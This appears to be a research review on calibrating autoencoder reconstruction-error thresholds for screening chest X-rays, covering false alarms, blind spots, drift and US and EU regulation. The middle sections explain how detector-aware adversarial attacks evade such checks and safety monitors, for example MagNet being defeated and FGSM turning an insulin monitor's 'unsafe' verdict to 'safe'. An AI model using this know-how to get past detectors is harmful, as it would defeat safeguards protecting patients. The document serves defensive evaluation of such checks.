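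Testing on the same examples used for tuning also makes detection look better than it is. In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), the 99th percentile of held-out normal errors was 0.0189, a threshold that should have produced about two false alarms on 229 normal images. The study instead used 0.00245, chosen on the test images so that the detector would miss no defects. The detector caught all 20 defects but also flagged about 113 normal images (49.3%). The paper describes the 20 out of 20 as a calibration result, not an independent estimate of detection.

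A threshold tuned on varied labelled examples may still give an unpredictable false positive rate on new data. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) tuned its thresholds on scans with several kinds of lesion, then applied them to healthy brains. The false positive rates differed widely between collections of healthy scans, suggesting that the methods were sensitive to scanning protocols or patient populations. The study calls threshold selection a key bottleneck for clinical use. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) points to the more basic problem that tuning uses up labelled data, which is already scarce.

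### Which rule works best?

*FourStat* compared several rules for choosing a cut-off on time series in which its detector had already located the anomaly, by the study's own measure. The table gives the range and simple average of the F1 scores across nine kinds of anomaly.

| Rule | Average F1 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.57 |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.62 |
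| Mean + 5 standard deviations | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.70 |
| Percentile | 0.29 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| Peaks over threshold | 0.49 | 0.29 to 0.68 |
| Block maxima | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.77 |

The extreme-value rules did best on average, but their advantage may come mostly from higher cut-offs. Raising k from 2 to 5 more than doubled the average F1 with no other change to the rule. A fair comparison would set every rule to the same target false positive rate and check how closely each one met it. F1 doesn't measure this because it combines false alarms with missed anomalies.

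Other studies found little difference between sensible rules. In the tunnel study, a 99th-percentile rule and two methods that held out groups of data gave F1 scores between 0.970 and 0.972. Liu and colleagues found that a plain percentile and the conformal rule produced exactly the same alerts. With their maximum of 6,000 calibration readings and a target of 0.5%, the plain percentile falls at about the 5,970th smallest error and the conformal cut-off is the 5,971st. In both studies, the choice of calibration data mattered far more than the choice of rule.

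Thresholds set from normal data can also perform as well as thresholds tuned on labelled faults. In the solar study, the best model's F1, averaged across installations, was 0.46 with a tuned threshold, 0.50 with the 95th percentile of normal scores and 0.46 with the 99th. When the study pooled all the days from all installations, F1 was 0.66 with the 95th percentile and 0.76 with the 99th. The best percentile therefore depends on how the results are averaged, so the company should choose the averaging method before it compares percentiles.

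### From a rate to a workload

If a hospital network sends 2,000 normal chest X-rays a day and the false positive rate is 1%, the autoencoder will reject about 20 of them, and staff will have to check each one. Chance alone would put the number between about 12 and 29 on most days. Calibration also adds uncertainty. If the cut-off is the 990th smallest of 999 calibration-set errors, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 34 a day.

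Even a tiny false-alarm rate is noticeable when measurements are frequent. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets a target of 0.1% for sensor data that arrives every ten seconds, or about one false alarm every three hours. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can lead staff to stop trusting a system.

Most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low. If four knee images arrive among the 2,000 chest X-rays and the autoencoder flags all four, 20 of the day's 24 alarms are false. This share, 83%, depends on how many anomalies arrive, so the company cannot calculate it from normal images alone.

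The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure directly limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged images. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m images, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × α/m, and flags the k images with the smallest p-values. In Hennhöfer and colleagues' demonstration on space-shuttle data, with a target α of 20%, 18% of the flags were false alarms and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

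The procedure is poorly suited to the X-ray product. With 999 calibration images, no p-value can be below 0.001, so in a batch of 2,000 with a 20% target, the procedure must flag either no images or at least ten. On a day with four knee X-rays, it would probably flag none. The hospital would also have to wait for the whole batch, which would delay the urgent patients the product is meant to put first. Versions that handle one image at a time exist, but they are more conservative.

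### Why the company can promise false positives but not detection

The false positive rate depends only on normal images, which the company can collect. If its sample is representative, the calibration scores show how often future normal images will score above the cut-off. The company can then check this rate on new normal images. For example, if 20 of 2,000 score above the cut-off, the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.6% to 1.5%.

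The detection rate depends on which unsuitable inputs might arrive. The company can collect knee X-rays, but it can't draw a representative sample of all the wrong body parts, corrupted files and images from faulty detectors that hospitals will send. A threshold might catch nearly all knee X-rays but hardly any chest X-rays taken from the side. The particle-physics study *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025) applied conformal thresholds to autoencoders trained on ordinary sprays of particles. The method controlled how often they flagged ordinary sprays, but detection varied with the kind of unusual event.

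A detector can meet a false positive guarantee without being useful. If the company replaced the reconstruction error with a random number, the conformal rule would still flag 1% of normal images on average, but it would also flag only 1% of knee images. Liu and colleagues' detector had a milder version of this problem. At one wind farm, it raised no false alarms on the three normal cases but missed all five faults.

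The company can make a narrower promise about anomalies it names and collects. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a method for controlling the share of fires that an alarm misses, and a related one that limits the error on one class by setting the cut-off at a chosen rank among that class's held-out scores. The calculation is the same as for a tolerance limit. If the company scores 299 representative knee X-rays and sets the cut-off just below the smallest reconstruction error, it can be 95% confident that the autoencoder will miss at most 1% of knees.

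That cut-off might reject far more than 1% of chest X-rays. The company can keep both promises only if the reconstruction errors for knee and chest X-rays barely overlap. It would need a new sample for hand X-rays.

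## What does a reconstruction-error threshold miss?

A threshold set on normal X-rays catches an unsuitable image only if the autoencoder reconstructs that image badly. Some unsuitable images have reconstruction errors as low as those of normal images, so no threshold can separate the two. A threshold that works at launch can also start rejecting too many normal images when a hospital buys a new scanner.

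### Small and faint anomalies

Some of the largest recent tests use brain scans. The tested methods learn from healthy brains and mark the parts of a new scan that look abnormal, often because those parts differ between the rebuilt scan and the original. Researchers compare the marked regions with an expert's outline of the damage using the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two regions' sizes, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

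*A Principled Approach to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a Dice score of 0.38 on stroke damage, beating all but one of the methods in its comparison. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* compared eight methods on several diseases and found scores from about 0.03 to 0.65. The methods did best on large, bright lesions. On white matter hyperintensities, which are often small, the best score was 0.13 with a threshold chosen on the test scans and 0.11 with one fixed beforehand. Lesion size affected the scores more than the scanner did.

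The Dice score measures whether a method marks the right tissue, whereas the X-ray company only needs to reject the whole image. But if it rejects images based on one average score, it can miss a fault that affects only a small area. Suppose a fault in the X-ray equipment spoils a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, and the rebuilt image is wrong by 0.3 at each of them. This adds 400 × 0.09 = 36 to the sum of squared errors, but only 0.0007 to the average over 50,176 pixels. An image that would have scored 0.008 now scores 0.0087, well below a threshold of 0.012.

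*Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2026) considers reconstruction errors useful for locating an anomaly but less reliable as a single score for an image. The company could score each image by its highest patch error instead of the average, but would then have to calibrate a new threshold.

### Anomalies that the autoencoder rebuilds well

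An autoencoder can also generalise too far. Suppose an autoencoder receives two numbers but can store only a single number. In its training data the two numbers are always equal, as in (1, 1) or (3, 3), so it learns to store their average and return it twice. Given (2, 4), it returns (3, 3), with a mean squared error of 1. Given (100, 100), which is far from anything in training, it returns (100, 100), with an error of 0.

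Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a well-trained linear autoencoder always reconstructs some inputs with low error, however far they are from its training data. Networks built from linear pieces can do the same beyond the edge of the training data, where they may stay linear.

They also trained an image autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, and found a shape resembling none of these digits that had an error of 0.014. The lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. (The pixels ran from 0 to 1, so these errors are probably sums over the image, not averages.) A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for normal images.

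Bouman and Heskes had to search for these shapes, which a hospital would be unlikely to produce by chance. The problem arose in only some networks, depending on the digits and the random seed. Regions of low error could also disappear after one pass through the training data and return after the next. For a company that retrains every year, this instability is the more worrying finding, because a new autoencoder could have a blind spot that the old one lacked, with no change in its false positive rate. Bouman and Heskes advise developers to search for such inputs before relying on a detector.

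Shortening the compressed list does not guarantee a fix, since the digit autoencoders had this problem while storing only two numbers per image. *Q-Former Autoencoder* (2025) describes the difficulty as rebuilding normal images well without also learning to rebuild abnormal ones. An autoencoder with too little capacity makes errors all over healthy tissue, which hide the errors that mark disease, while one with too much may reproduce the disease. *CFR-Net* (2026) adds that this conflict is worst for subtle lesions intertwined with normal anatomy.

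*Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of eight years of research, warns that better reconstruction does not guarantee better detection. An updated autoencoder with a lower average error on chest X-rays may also reconstruct knee X-rays better, which would make them harder to flag, so the company would have to test it on knee X-rays too.

More training data may not help much. In the brain-scan comparison, most methods detected lesions almost as well with 3% of the training scans as with all of them. Data quality matters more. The review cites evidence that detection can deteriorate badly when only 3% of the supposedly healthy training data contains disease. A company that retrains on unscreened hospital images would first need to remove misfiled ones, such as knee scans.

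### Inputs designed to pass the check

An attack aimed only at the classifier may also pass the autoencoder's check. If the attack changes each pixel by at most four grey levels, or about 0.016 on a 0-to-1 scale, the average squared change is at most 0.00025. If the autoencoder removed the change completely, and the change was unrelated to the existing reconstruction errors, the reconstruction error would rise by at most 0.00025, about a fiftieth of a threshold of 0.012.

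An attacker who takes the detector into account can design images to evade it. MagNet, a defence from 2017, used autoencoders to reject adversarial images, and Carlini and Wagner defeated it the same year with attacks designed around it. In *Adversarial Robustness Study of Convolutional Neural Network for Lumbar Disk Shape Reconstruction* (2021), Chen, Qian and colleagues found a similar weakness in a network that outlined discs in MRI scans of the lower spine. They added a reconstruction check like the one in the chest X-ray prototype Chester. They altered CT images of lungs until the network drew almost the same outlines as it did for real spines.

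A person could easily tell that these were not spine scans, but the altered lung images usually had lower reconstruction errors than the real spine images, so the area under the ROC curve was below 0.5. The network's extra connections, which carried fine detail around the compressed list, may have made the check unusually weak, and an ordinary autoencoder might have done better.

Other kinds of detector can fail in the same way. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained monitors to recognise unsafe commands in a simulated insulin-delivery system. In one example, a tiny change to the input, made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changed a monitor's prediction from "unsafe" with 93.39% confidence to "safe" with 99.98%. Adding medical safety rules to the training reduced the share of predictions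 that changed, by up to 54.2% on average.

### How far a small change can move the score

A company can sometimes prove that a small change to an input won't reverse its rejection. A score has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by ε moves the score by at most L × ε. *EcoDefender* (Jamshidi, Bellaïche and Abdul Wahab, 2025) uses this to define a safety margin for a detector of attacks on networked devices. If the score exceeds the threshold by more than L × ε, no change of size ε or less can bring it below the threshold.

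Their own score combines reconstruction error with the output of an isolation forest, which measures how quickly random splits of the data separate an input from the rest. That output jumps when an input crosses a split, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The margin is therefore valid only for the reconstruction error.

For an autoencoder, it is easiest to work with the square root of the mean squared error. Suppose that changing the input by some ℓ2 distance moves the rebuilt image by at most K times that distance. The difference between the image and its rebuilt version then moves by at most 1 + K times the distance. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, this gives

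change in root error ≤ (1 + K) × ε

If K is 1 and ε is 4/255, the root error can move by at most 0.031. A threshold of 0.012 corresponds to a root error of 0.110, so an attacker cannot reverse a rejection if the root error exceeds 0.141, or a mean squared error of about 0.020. Rejected images with a mean squared error between 0.012 and 0.020 have no such guarantee. An attacker also cannot force the rejection of an image whose mean squared error is below about 0.006.

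A small enough K is hard to find. The simplest method multiplies the constants of all the layers, so ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024. The bound on the root error's movement would then be about 16, which is useless because the root error cannot exceed 1. Even a small K would not solve the earlier problem. The margin protects only images that already have high scores, so an abnormal image that the autoencoder rebuilds perfectly would still pass.

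### Combining the detector with the classifier

Hospitals receive the output of the whole product, so the company needs a measure that covers both programs. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, define two:

- Clean system accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right and the detector accepts.
- Attacked system accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets right or the detector flags.

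Their detector looks for inconsistency between the classifier's layers rather than reconstruction error in the image. Small helper networks estimate the values in earlier layers from those in the last one, and large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. A second check measures how much slight transformations of the image change the classifier's answer. The idea comes from applying Lipschitz reasoning to each layer separately. In tests on 12 combinations of network and image collection, at least one layer amplified the change beyond its normal limit for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images with ordinary changes such as cropping or noise.

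The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255. The last two columns can be calculated from the others and show what happened to the attacked images that the detector did not flag.

| False positive rate | Clean system accuracy | Attacked system accuracy | Attacked, flagged | Attacked, accepted and right | Attacked, accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 92.5% | 25.8% | – | 25.8% | 74.2% |
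| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 57.7% | 13.8% | 28.6% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 76.1% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

At a 10% false positive rate, attacked system accuracy is 97.3%, but the product gives a correct answer on only 1.8% of the attacked images. Nearly all the rest of the score comes from flagging X-rays and withholding an answer. This keeps a patient with a collapsed lung safe if a radiologist reads the flagged X-ray immediately, but if it goes into the ordinary queue, the patient waits as long as if the classifier had missed the collapse. A company that wants to count withheld answers as successes should therefore have to show how quickly someone reads the flagged X-rays. It should also report correct, wrong and withheld answers separately.

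The best setting depends on how often attacks occur. If a share p of inputs is attacked, overall accuracy is (1 − p) times system accuracy on clean inputs plus p times system accuracy on attacked inputs. By this measure, the 10% setting beats the 1% setting only if attackers alter more than about 22% of images. Few hospitals would expect that, and the 10% setting withholds ten times as many normal images.

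When p is unknown, Yun and colleagues choose the setting with the highest product of the two accuracies, because overall accuracy can never fall below that product. This rule selects the 10% setting. However, overall accuracy also can't fall below the smaller of the two accuracies, which is always at least as high as their product. By this tighter limit, the 5% setting is best, with overall accuracy of at least 88.5% however common attacks are. The company should decide in advance which rule it will use to choose the setting.

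In these tests, neither FGSM nor ordinary PGD took the detector into account. Attacked system accuracy at the 5% setting was 99.3% against ordinary PGD. When Yun and colleagues used a PGD attack that was also designed to keep the detector's score low, accuracy fell to between 20.7% and 23.4%, counting only images that the classifier got right before the attack.

Against another detector-aware attack at the same budget and false positive rate, the new detector scored 33.7%, while its closest rival scored 13.8% and four older detectors scored 0%. With a smaller budget of 0.01, the rival did better, scoring 88.4% to the new detector's 75.4%.

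Adding the detector to an adversarially trained classifier gave much higher figures. In one test, the system's accuracy under attack rose from 55.9% without the detector to 83.1% with it. In another, which again counted only images the classifier had first got right, accuracy was about 93% at the 5% setting. These figures are upper bounds, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried stronger detector-aware attacks. The results suggest that a detector is more useful when added to a robust classifier than when used in place of one.

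### When normal images change

The promised false positive rate holds only while new normal images resemble the calibration set. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% rate on clean images and then applied it to harmlessly distorted ones:

| Change to the images | False positive rate, original threshold | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
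| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Real scanners can have a similar effect. In the brain-scan comparison, the reconstruction method IterMask wrongly marked 1.7% of the tissue in healthy brains from a familiar scanner. With the same threshold, it marked 14.2% and 16.0% in two other healthy groups. These are shares of tissue, not of patients, and the groups may have differed in more than their scanners. All the methods marked more tissue in older people and in men. One method marked 1.05% in men and 0.60% in women. A hospital with a different mix of patients could therefore exceed the promised rate even without new equipment.

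The X-ray company can look for drift without knowing which images are abnormal. Jamshidi and colleagues compare a sliding window of recent scores with the scores from normal training data. The company could do the same and also count daily rejections. With the earlier figures of 2,000 normal images a day and a 1% false positive rate, it would expect 20 rejections a day, so a jump to 60 would be obvious.

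A total can hide a problem with one machine, though. Suppose a new scanner produces 20 of the 2,000 daily images and the autoencoder rejects 10% of them. The expected total rises only from 20 to about 22, well within the usual daily variation. If the company counted rejections by scanner, it would find about 60 from the new one in 30 days, where it expected six. The company should also investigate a fall in rejections. A scanner that produces smoother images might lower every reconstruction error, so more images of knees would pass.

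A change in the scores doesn't show what caused it. Rejections might rise because a new scanner has changed normal images or because a faulty one is corrupting them, so someone has to look at the rejected images. If they are normal, the company can collect more images from the new scanner and recalibrate, which brought all five rates in the table back to about 5%. But for noise and pixelation, this meant raising the threshold. A higher threshold will accept more abnormal images unless their scores have also risen, so the company also has to repeat its tests on knees.

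Calibrating on several kinds of image from the start may avoid some of this work. In a related test, Yun and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of normal images, but calibrated it only on noisy ones, and it flagged 65.6% of normal cropped images. When they calibrated on cropped, flipped and noisy images together, the threshold flagged between 4.3% and 5.6% of normal images of each kind.

EcoDefender can also adjust its threshold automatically to keep the share of alerts within a fixed budget. This keeps the workload steady, but it could be dangerous in the X-ray product. If a faulty scanner corrupted 10% of all images, a threshold that always rejected 1% would rise until it accepted at least 90% of the corrupted ones, and the number of rejections would still look normal.

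## What do US and EU rules ask for?

US law lets a manufacturer get a test authorised once and then release each new version that passes it. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for planned changes and also requires measures against adversarial examples. Neither law specifies an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score. The X-ray company would have to propose all three, and in the US it could then be legally bound by what it proposed.

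### The law behind a US plan

Most companies need the FDA's permission to sell a new medical device. The riskiest devices go through premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding review. Many others, probably including the X-ray product, take a shorter route called a 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A third route, De Novo, is for devices with no suitable predecessor.

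A company normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, removing that requirement for changes consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised. The FDA explained in a webinar that the section covers every type of device, not only software or AI. Section 515C allows the agency to set performance requirements for changes made under a plan, so the FDA could make a minimum accuracy under attack a condition of authorisation.

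The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the FDA's August 2025 guidance on these plans as nonbinding recommendations, and a company may satisfy the statute in some other way. Once the FDA authorises a plan, however, the company has to follow it. The FDA considers that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which means that nobody may legally sell it, and the agency can respond with a seizure or an injunction. A robustness figure that no rule requires can therefore become enforceable if the company includes it in an authorised plan.

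### The three parts of a plan

The FDA published its detailed recommendations in December 2024 and replaced that text in August 2025. The FDA still recommends a plan that covers the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The December 2024 text gives each part a name:

- The Description of Modifications lists the planned changes, which should be few, specific and testable. The X-ray company might list yearly retraining on new images and support for additional scanner models.
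- The Modification Protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The acceptance criteria belong here.
- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

The Impact Assessment should also cover how one change affects another. For example, a retrained autoencoder may pass a different set of images to the classifier, so the company could not assess the two programs separately.

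The company has to say whether an update will be the same everywhere or vary between hospitals. Setting a separate reconstruction-error threshold for each hospital's scanners would be a local change, and the plan would need to describe the conditions that justify it. The FDA suggests limits on how far automatic changes can go. One such limit would be a maximum threshold, which would stop an automatic system from raising the threshold until corrupted images passed.

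In its list of questions for the protocol, the FDA also asks how a company that plans to reuse test data will prevent its developers from learning too much about the data. It also asks how the company will check that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the device detects), does not come with an unacceptable loss in another.

### When an update fails

The protocol should state that if an update misses its acceptance criteria and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company will record the failure and not release the update. The previous version stays in use. The company may repeat the test if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. A damaged image file might qualify. An update that scored 69% against a promised 70% would still fail even if a rerun with a new random seed gave 71%.

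The company makes that judgement itself, and the FDA relies on the company's quality system, which is the set of internal procedures and records that the law requires. To make its promise credible, a company would define the permitted reasons for a retest before running one.

These criteria apply to updates, not to the version already in hospitals. Suppose the company releases a classifier with 72% accuracy under PGD, and a year later someone publishes an attack that reduces its accuracy to 30%. Because no update has failed, the acceptance criterion would not require the company to act, although the company would still have its general duties to manage risks and correct unsafe devices.

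The company also could not simply add the new attack to its plan, because the FDA expects that modifying an authorised plan will generally require a new marketing submission. It could run the stronger attack as an extra test and hold back any update that did badly, but the official pass mark would still refer to the old attack.

### The patient monitor

The FDA illustrates an acceptance criterion with hypothetical intensive-care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. StarFish Medical, a device-engineering firm, describes the same example in its account of the current guidance.

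The plan requires the false alarm rate to improve significantly and sensitivity to stay within a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the manufacturer and the FDA agree to tolerate. The example uses placeholders for the numbers, with a baseline sensitivity of y% and a margin of z%.

Suppose the baseline is 90% and the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer runs both versions on the same 1,000 emergencies. The old version detects 900 and the new one detects 890, missing 40 that the old version caught but catching 30 that it missed. The estimated loss is one point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6. The update passes because even the largest loss in the interval is smaller than three points. With 300 emergencies and the same proportions, the interval would extend to a loss of about four points and the update would fail.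 Testing too few cases therefore makes it harder to pass, which gives manufacturers a good reason to test enough.

Each update is compared with the original device so that small losses can't add up to a large one. If each update only had to stay within three points of the previous version, five updates could each lose two points and pass, for a total loss of ten. The FDA also recommends testing against the most recent version, which would reveal a sudden fall that the comparison with the original might hide.

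The X-ray company could use the same form for accuracy under attack. It would not have to justify an absolute number, but a retrained classifier with masked gradients could still pass by making the attack fail.

The guidance has five other imaginary devices, whose criteria take several forms:

| Device | Change that the plan allows | Acceptance criterion | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|---|
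| Skin-lesion software | Use on more phones and tablets | A minimum performance, and a minimum camera specification | Use with a thermal camera |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for a group of patients | Variability within ±x%, with limits on adverse events | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound | Retraining | Sensitivity and specificity both significantly better | A new claim about some child patients |
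| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Retraining, and use with more X-ray machines | Sensitivity raised from x% to z%, and equivalent results on new machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |
| Optical imaging for cancer | Faster detection | Sensitivity and specificity above a set level | Use on patients outside the intended group |

Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the device correctly clears. Like the X-ray company's product, the feeding-tube software moves urgent chest X-rays up a radiologist's queue. Its hypothetical manufacturer finds that it can detect collapsed lungs as accurately as misplaced tubes. Despite this result, the new function still needs a submission because the plan did not mention it.

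All six examples use ordinary clinical performance, and none has a criterion for altered inputs. The guidance does not mention FGSM, PGD or reconstruction error in its recommendations for the protocol. A company could still use them, since it can choose its own metrics, but the guidance has no example to follow.

### The draft guidance on AI devices

A second document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers what a company should send the FDA about any AI device, with or without a plan for changes. It came out as a draft in January 2025 and was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finishing it among its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will be a recommendation.

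The draft asks the company to set success criteria before the study and justify them clinically. It also asks for a statistical analysis plan and a reason for the sample size. The company should not adjust the model after seeing the test data. If it departs from the study plan or repeats a test, it should explain why.

The FDA wants companies to compare the end of a 95% confidence interval with the performance goal, because the estimate alone ignores chance. Suppose the goal for the X-ray classifier is a sensitivity of at least 80%. If it detects 45 of 50 collapsed lungs, the estimate is 90%, but Wilson's method gives an interval of 78.6% to 95.7%. The classifier fails because the lower end is below 80%. If it detects 450 of 500, the estimate is still 90%, but the interval is 87.1% to 92.3%, so it passes.

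The draft includes a hypothetical public summary for software that screens heart recordings. Its study had 25,000 patients and required lower confidence limits of at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for the share of positive results that were correct. The software's sensitivity was 84% (confidence interval 82.9% to 85%), and 55.3% of its positive results were correct (54.1% to 56.4%). These goals are part of the example, and the FDA does not set them for other devices.

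A reader could also easily take the wrong figure from that summary. Its table comparing the software with an older device lists a sensitivity of 87%, which comes from data used during development, whereas the independent study found 84%. The older device's sensitivity is 82%, so using the independent figure cuts the software's apparent advantage from five points to two. On cybersecurity, the summary states only that the company carried out testing and supplied documentation. A hospital reading such a summary would not learn whether anyone had tested the model against attacks, or how it scored.

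### Foreseeable changes and deliberate ones

In the draft's section on validation, the FDA asks companies to assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as far as the risk warrants. An appendix mentions shifted or rotated images, changes in light and random noise, especially for software that relies on a phone's camera. For repeated readings, it suggests the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean). These measures describe typical variation and would not reveal the worst effect that an input change within a set limit could have.

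The draft covers deliberate changes to inputs under cybersecurity, where it lists "model evasion", its term for attacks with adversarial examples. It suggests two defences, adversarial training and a strict check that inputs conform to expected patterns. The FDA asks companies that use adversarial training to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy. An autoencoder could do the input check, though a change of a few grey levels may barely affect its reconstruction error.

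The draft's minimum list of security tests includes fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed data, and penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break in. A program can pass both tests and still misread every X-ray that PGD has altered, because those X-rays are valid files and submitting them requires no break-in. The company must explain why its tests suit the risks to its model, so a reviewer could ask for a gradient-based attack. But the draft's validation and cybersecurity sections name neither FGSM nor PGD and set no robustness score.

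The draft has more specific advice for a program that works like the autoencoder, although it does not mention reconstruction error there either. Some devices use a quality-control step to discard poor images before the main model sees them. The FDA warns that the discarded images may be difficult cases rather than poor images, in which case the step raises measured accuracy by excluding the patients on whom the model would fail. It recommends reporting the share of discarded cases and recalculating performance as if the model had got all of them wrong.

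| 1,000 proper chest X-rays | Rejected | Correct among those accepted | Accuracy on accepted images | Accuracy if every rejection is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | 50 | 912 of 950 | 96.0% | 91.2% |
| Strict threshold | 150 | 833 of 850 | 98.0% | 83.3% |

In this invented example, the strict threshold looks two points better if the company ignores rejected images and almost eight points worse if it counts them as errors. Under the draft, companies should also explain how they determined any thresholds, so the rule for setting the reconstruction-error cut-off would belong in the submission.

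A promise about false positives also needs checking after launch. The draft recommends that companies monitor shifts in input data. The FDA can make monitoring a condition of approval for a PMA device, but it generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) unless the rules for that type of device do. The X-ray company's checks on rejection rates would therefore probably be voluntary.

### Cybersecurity law and standards

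Section 524B of the same US Act requires manufacturers of "cyber devices" to have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. Cyber devices are, broadly, those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The statute does not define reasonable assurance in terms of a model's accuracy under attack.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026, recommends ways to meet this duty. It replaced a version from June 2025. RAPS reports that the FDA revised it under its Level 2 procedure, partly to match new quality-system rules based on the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA uses that procedure for existing practices and minor changes, so the new version is unlikely to add a robustness test.

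The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a standards body, published a more specialised consensus report in 2025, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515). According to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, the report supplements AAMI's general standard on device security and covers only threats that are particular to machine learning or affect it differently. It includes 15 types of threat, one of which is "adversarial evasion", according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*.

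According to Arnett, the FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards effective 19 February 2026. A company can cite the report in its submission as an accepted reference but does not have to use it. Hogan Lovells says CR515 helps companies identify threats, assess their effects on patients and choose protections. A company can do all of this without committing to a score. The report also covers 15 threats in 26 pages, which leaves little space for the detail an attack test needs.

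Companies may face more questions than the documents suggest. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises manufacturers, reports that the FDA is asking dramatically more cybersecurity questions about AI devices, even those whose only connection is a USB port. Its examples concern control of data, poisoned training data and access to personal information. These examples show that reviewers are interested in AI-specific risks, but not that reviewers routinely ask for accuracy under attack.

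### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every EU country. Its main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis usually needs this assessment, so the X-ray product would probably be high-risk.

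Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It treats accidents and attacks separately, much as the FDA's draft does. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs or performance. The Act calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it also calls adversarial examples.

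This is more explicit than any provision of US device law, but it sets no minimum robust accuracy. A company could respond to adversarial examples by training the model to resist them, detecting them, or restricting who can submit images. It could also cite the phrase "where appropriate" to argue that some measures do not suit its product. That argument is stronger for a hospital X-ray system that accepts files only from its own scanners than for a website that accepts uploads from anyone.

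Article 15 requires the provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for the system, to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. The X-ray company would therefore have to tell hospitals how robust its system is, but it could choose how to measure robustness.

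The provision closest to an acceptance criterion is in Article 9, on risk management. It requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic thresholds". A minimum accuracy under attack, with a confidence limit, seems to fit, as does a maximum false positive rate for the autoencoder. A reconstruction-error cut-off alone fits less well because reconstruction error is not a probability.

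These duties are legally binding, and a provider that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It remains uncertain how a court or regulator would decide that a model's robustness was too low to be "appropriate".

### Changes determined in advance

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act, after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

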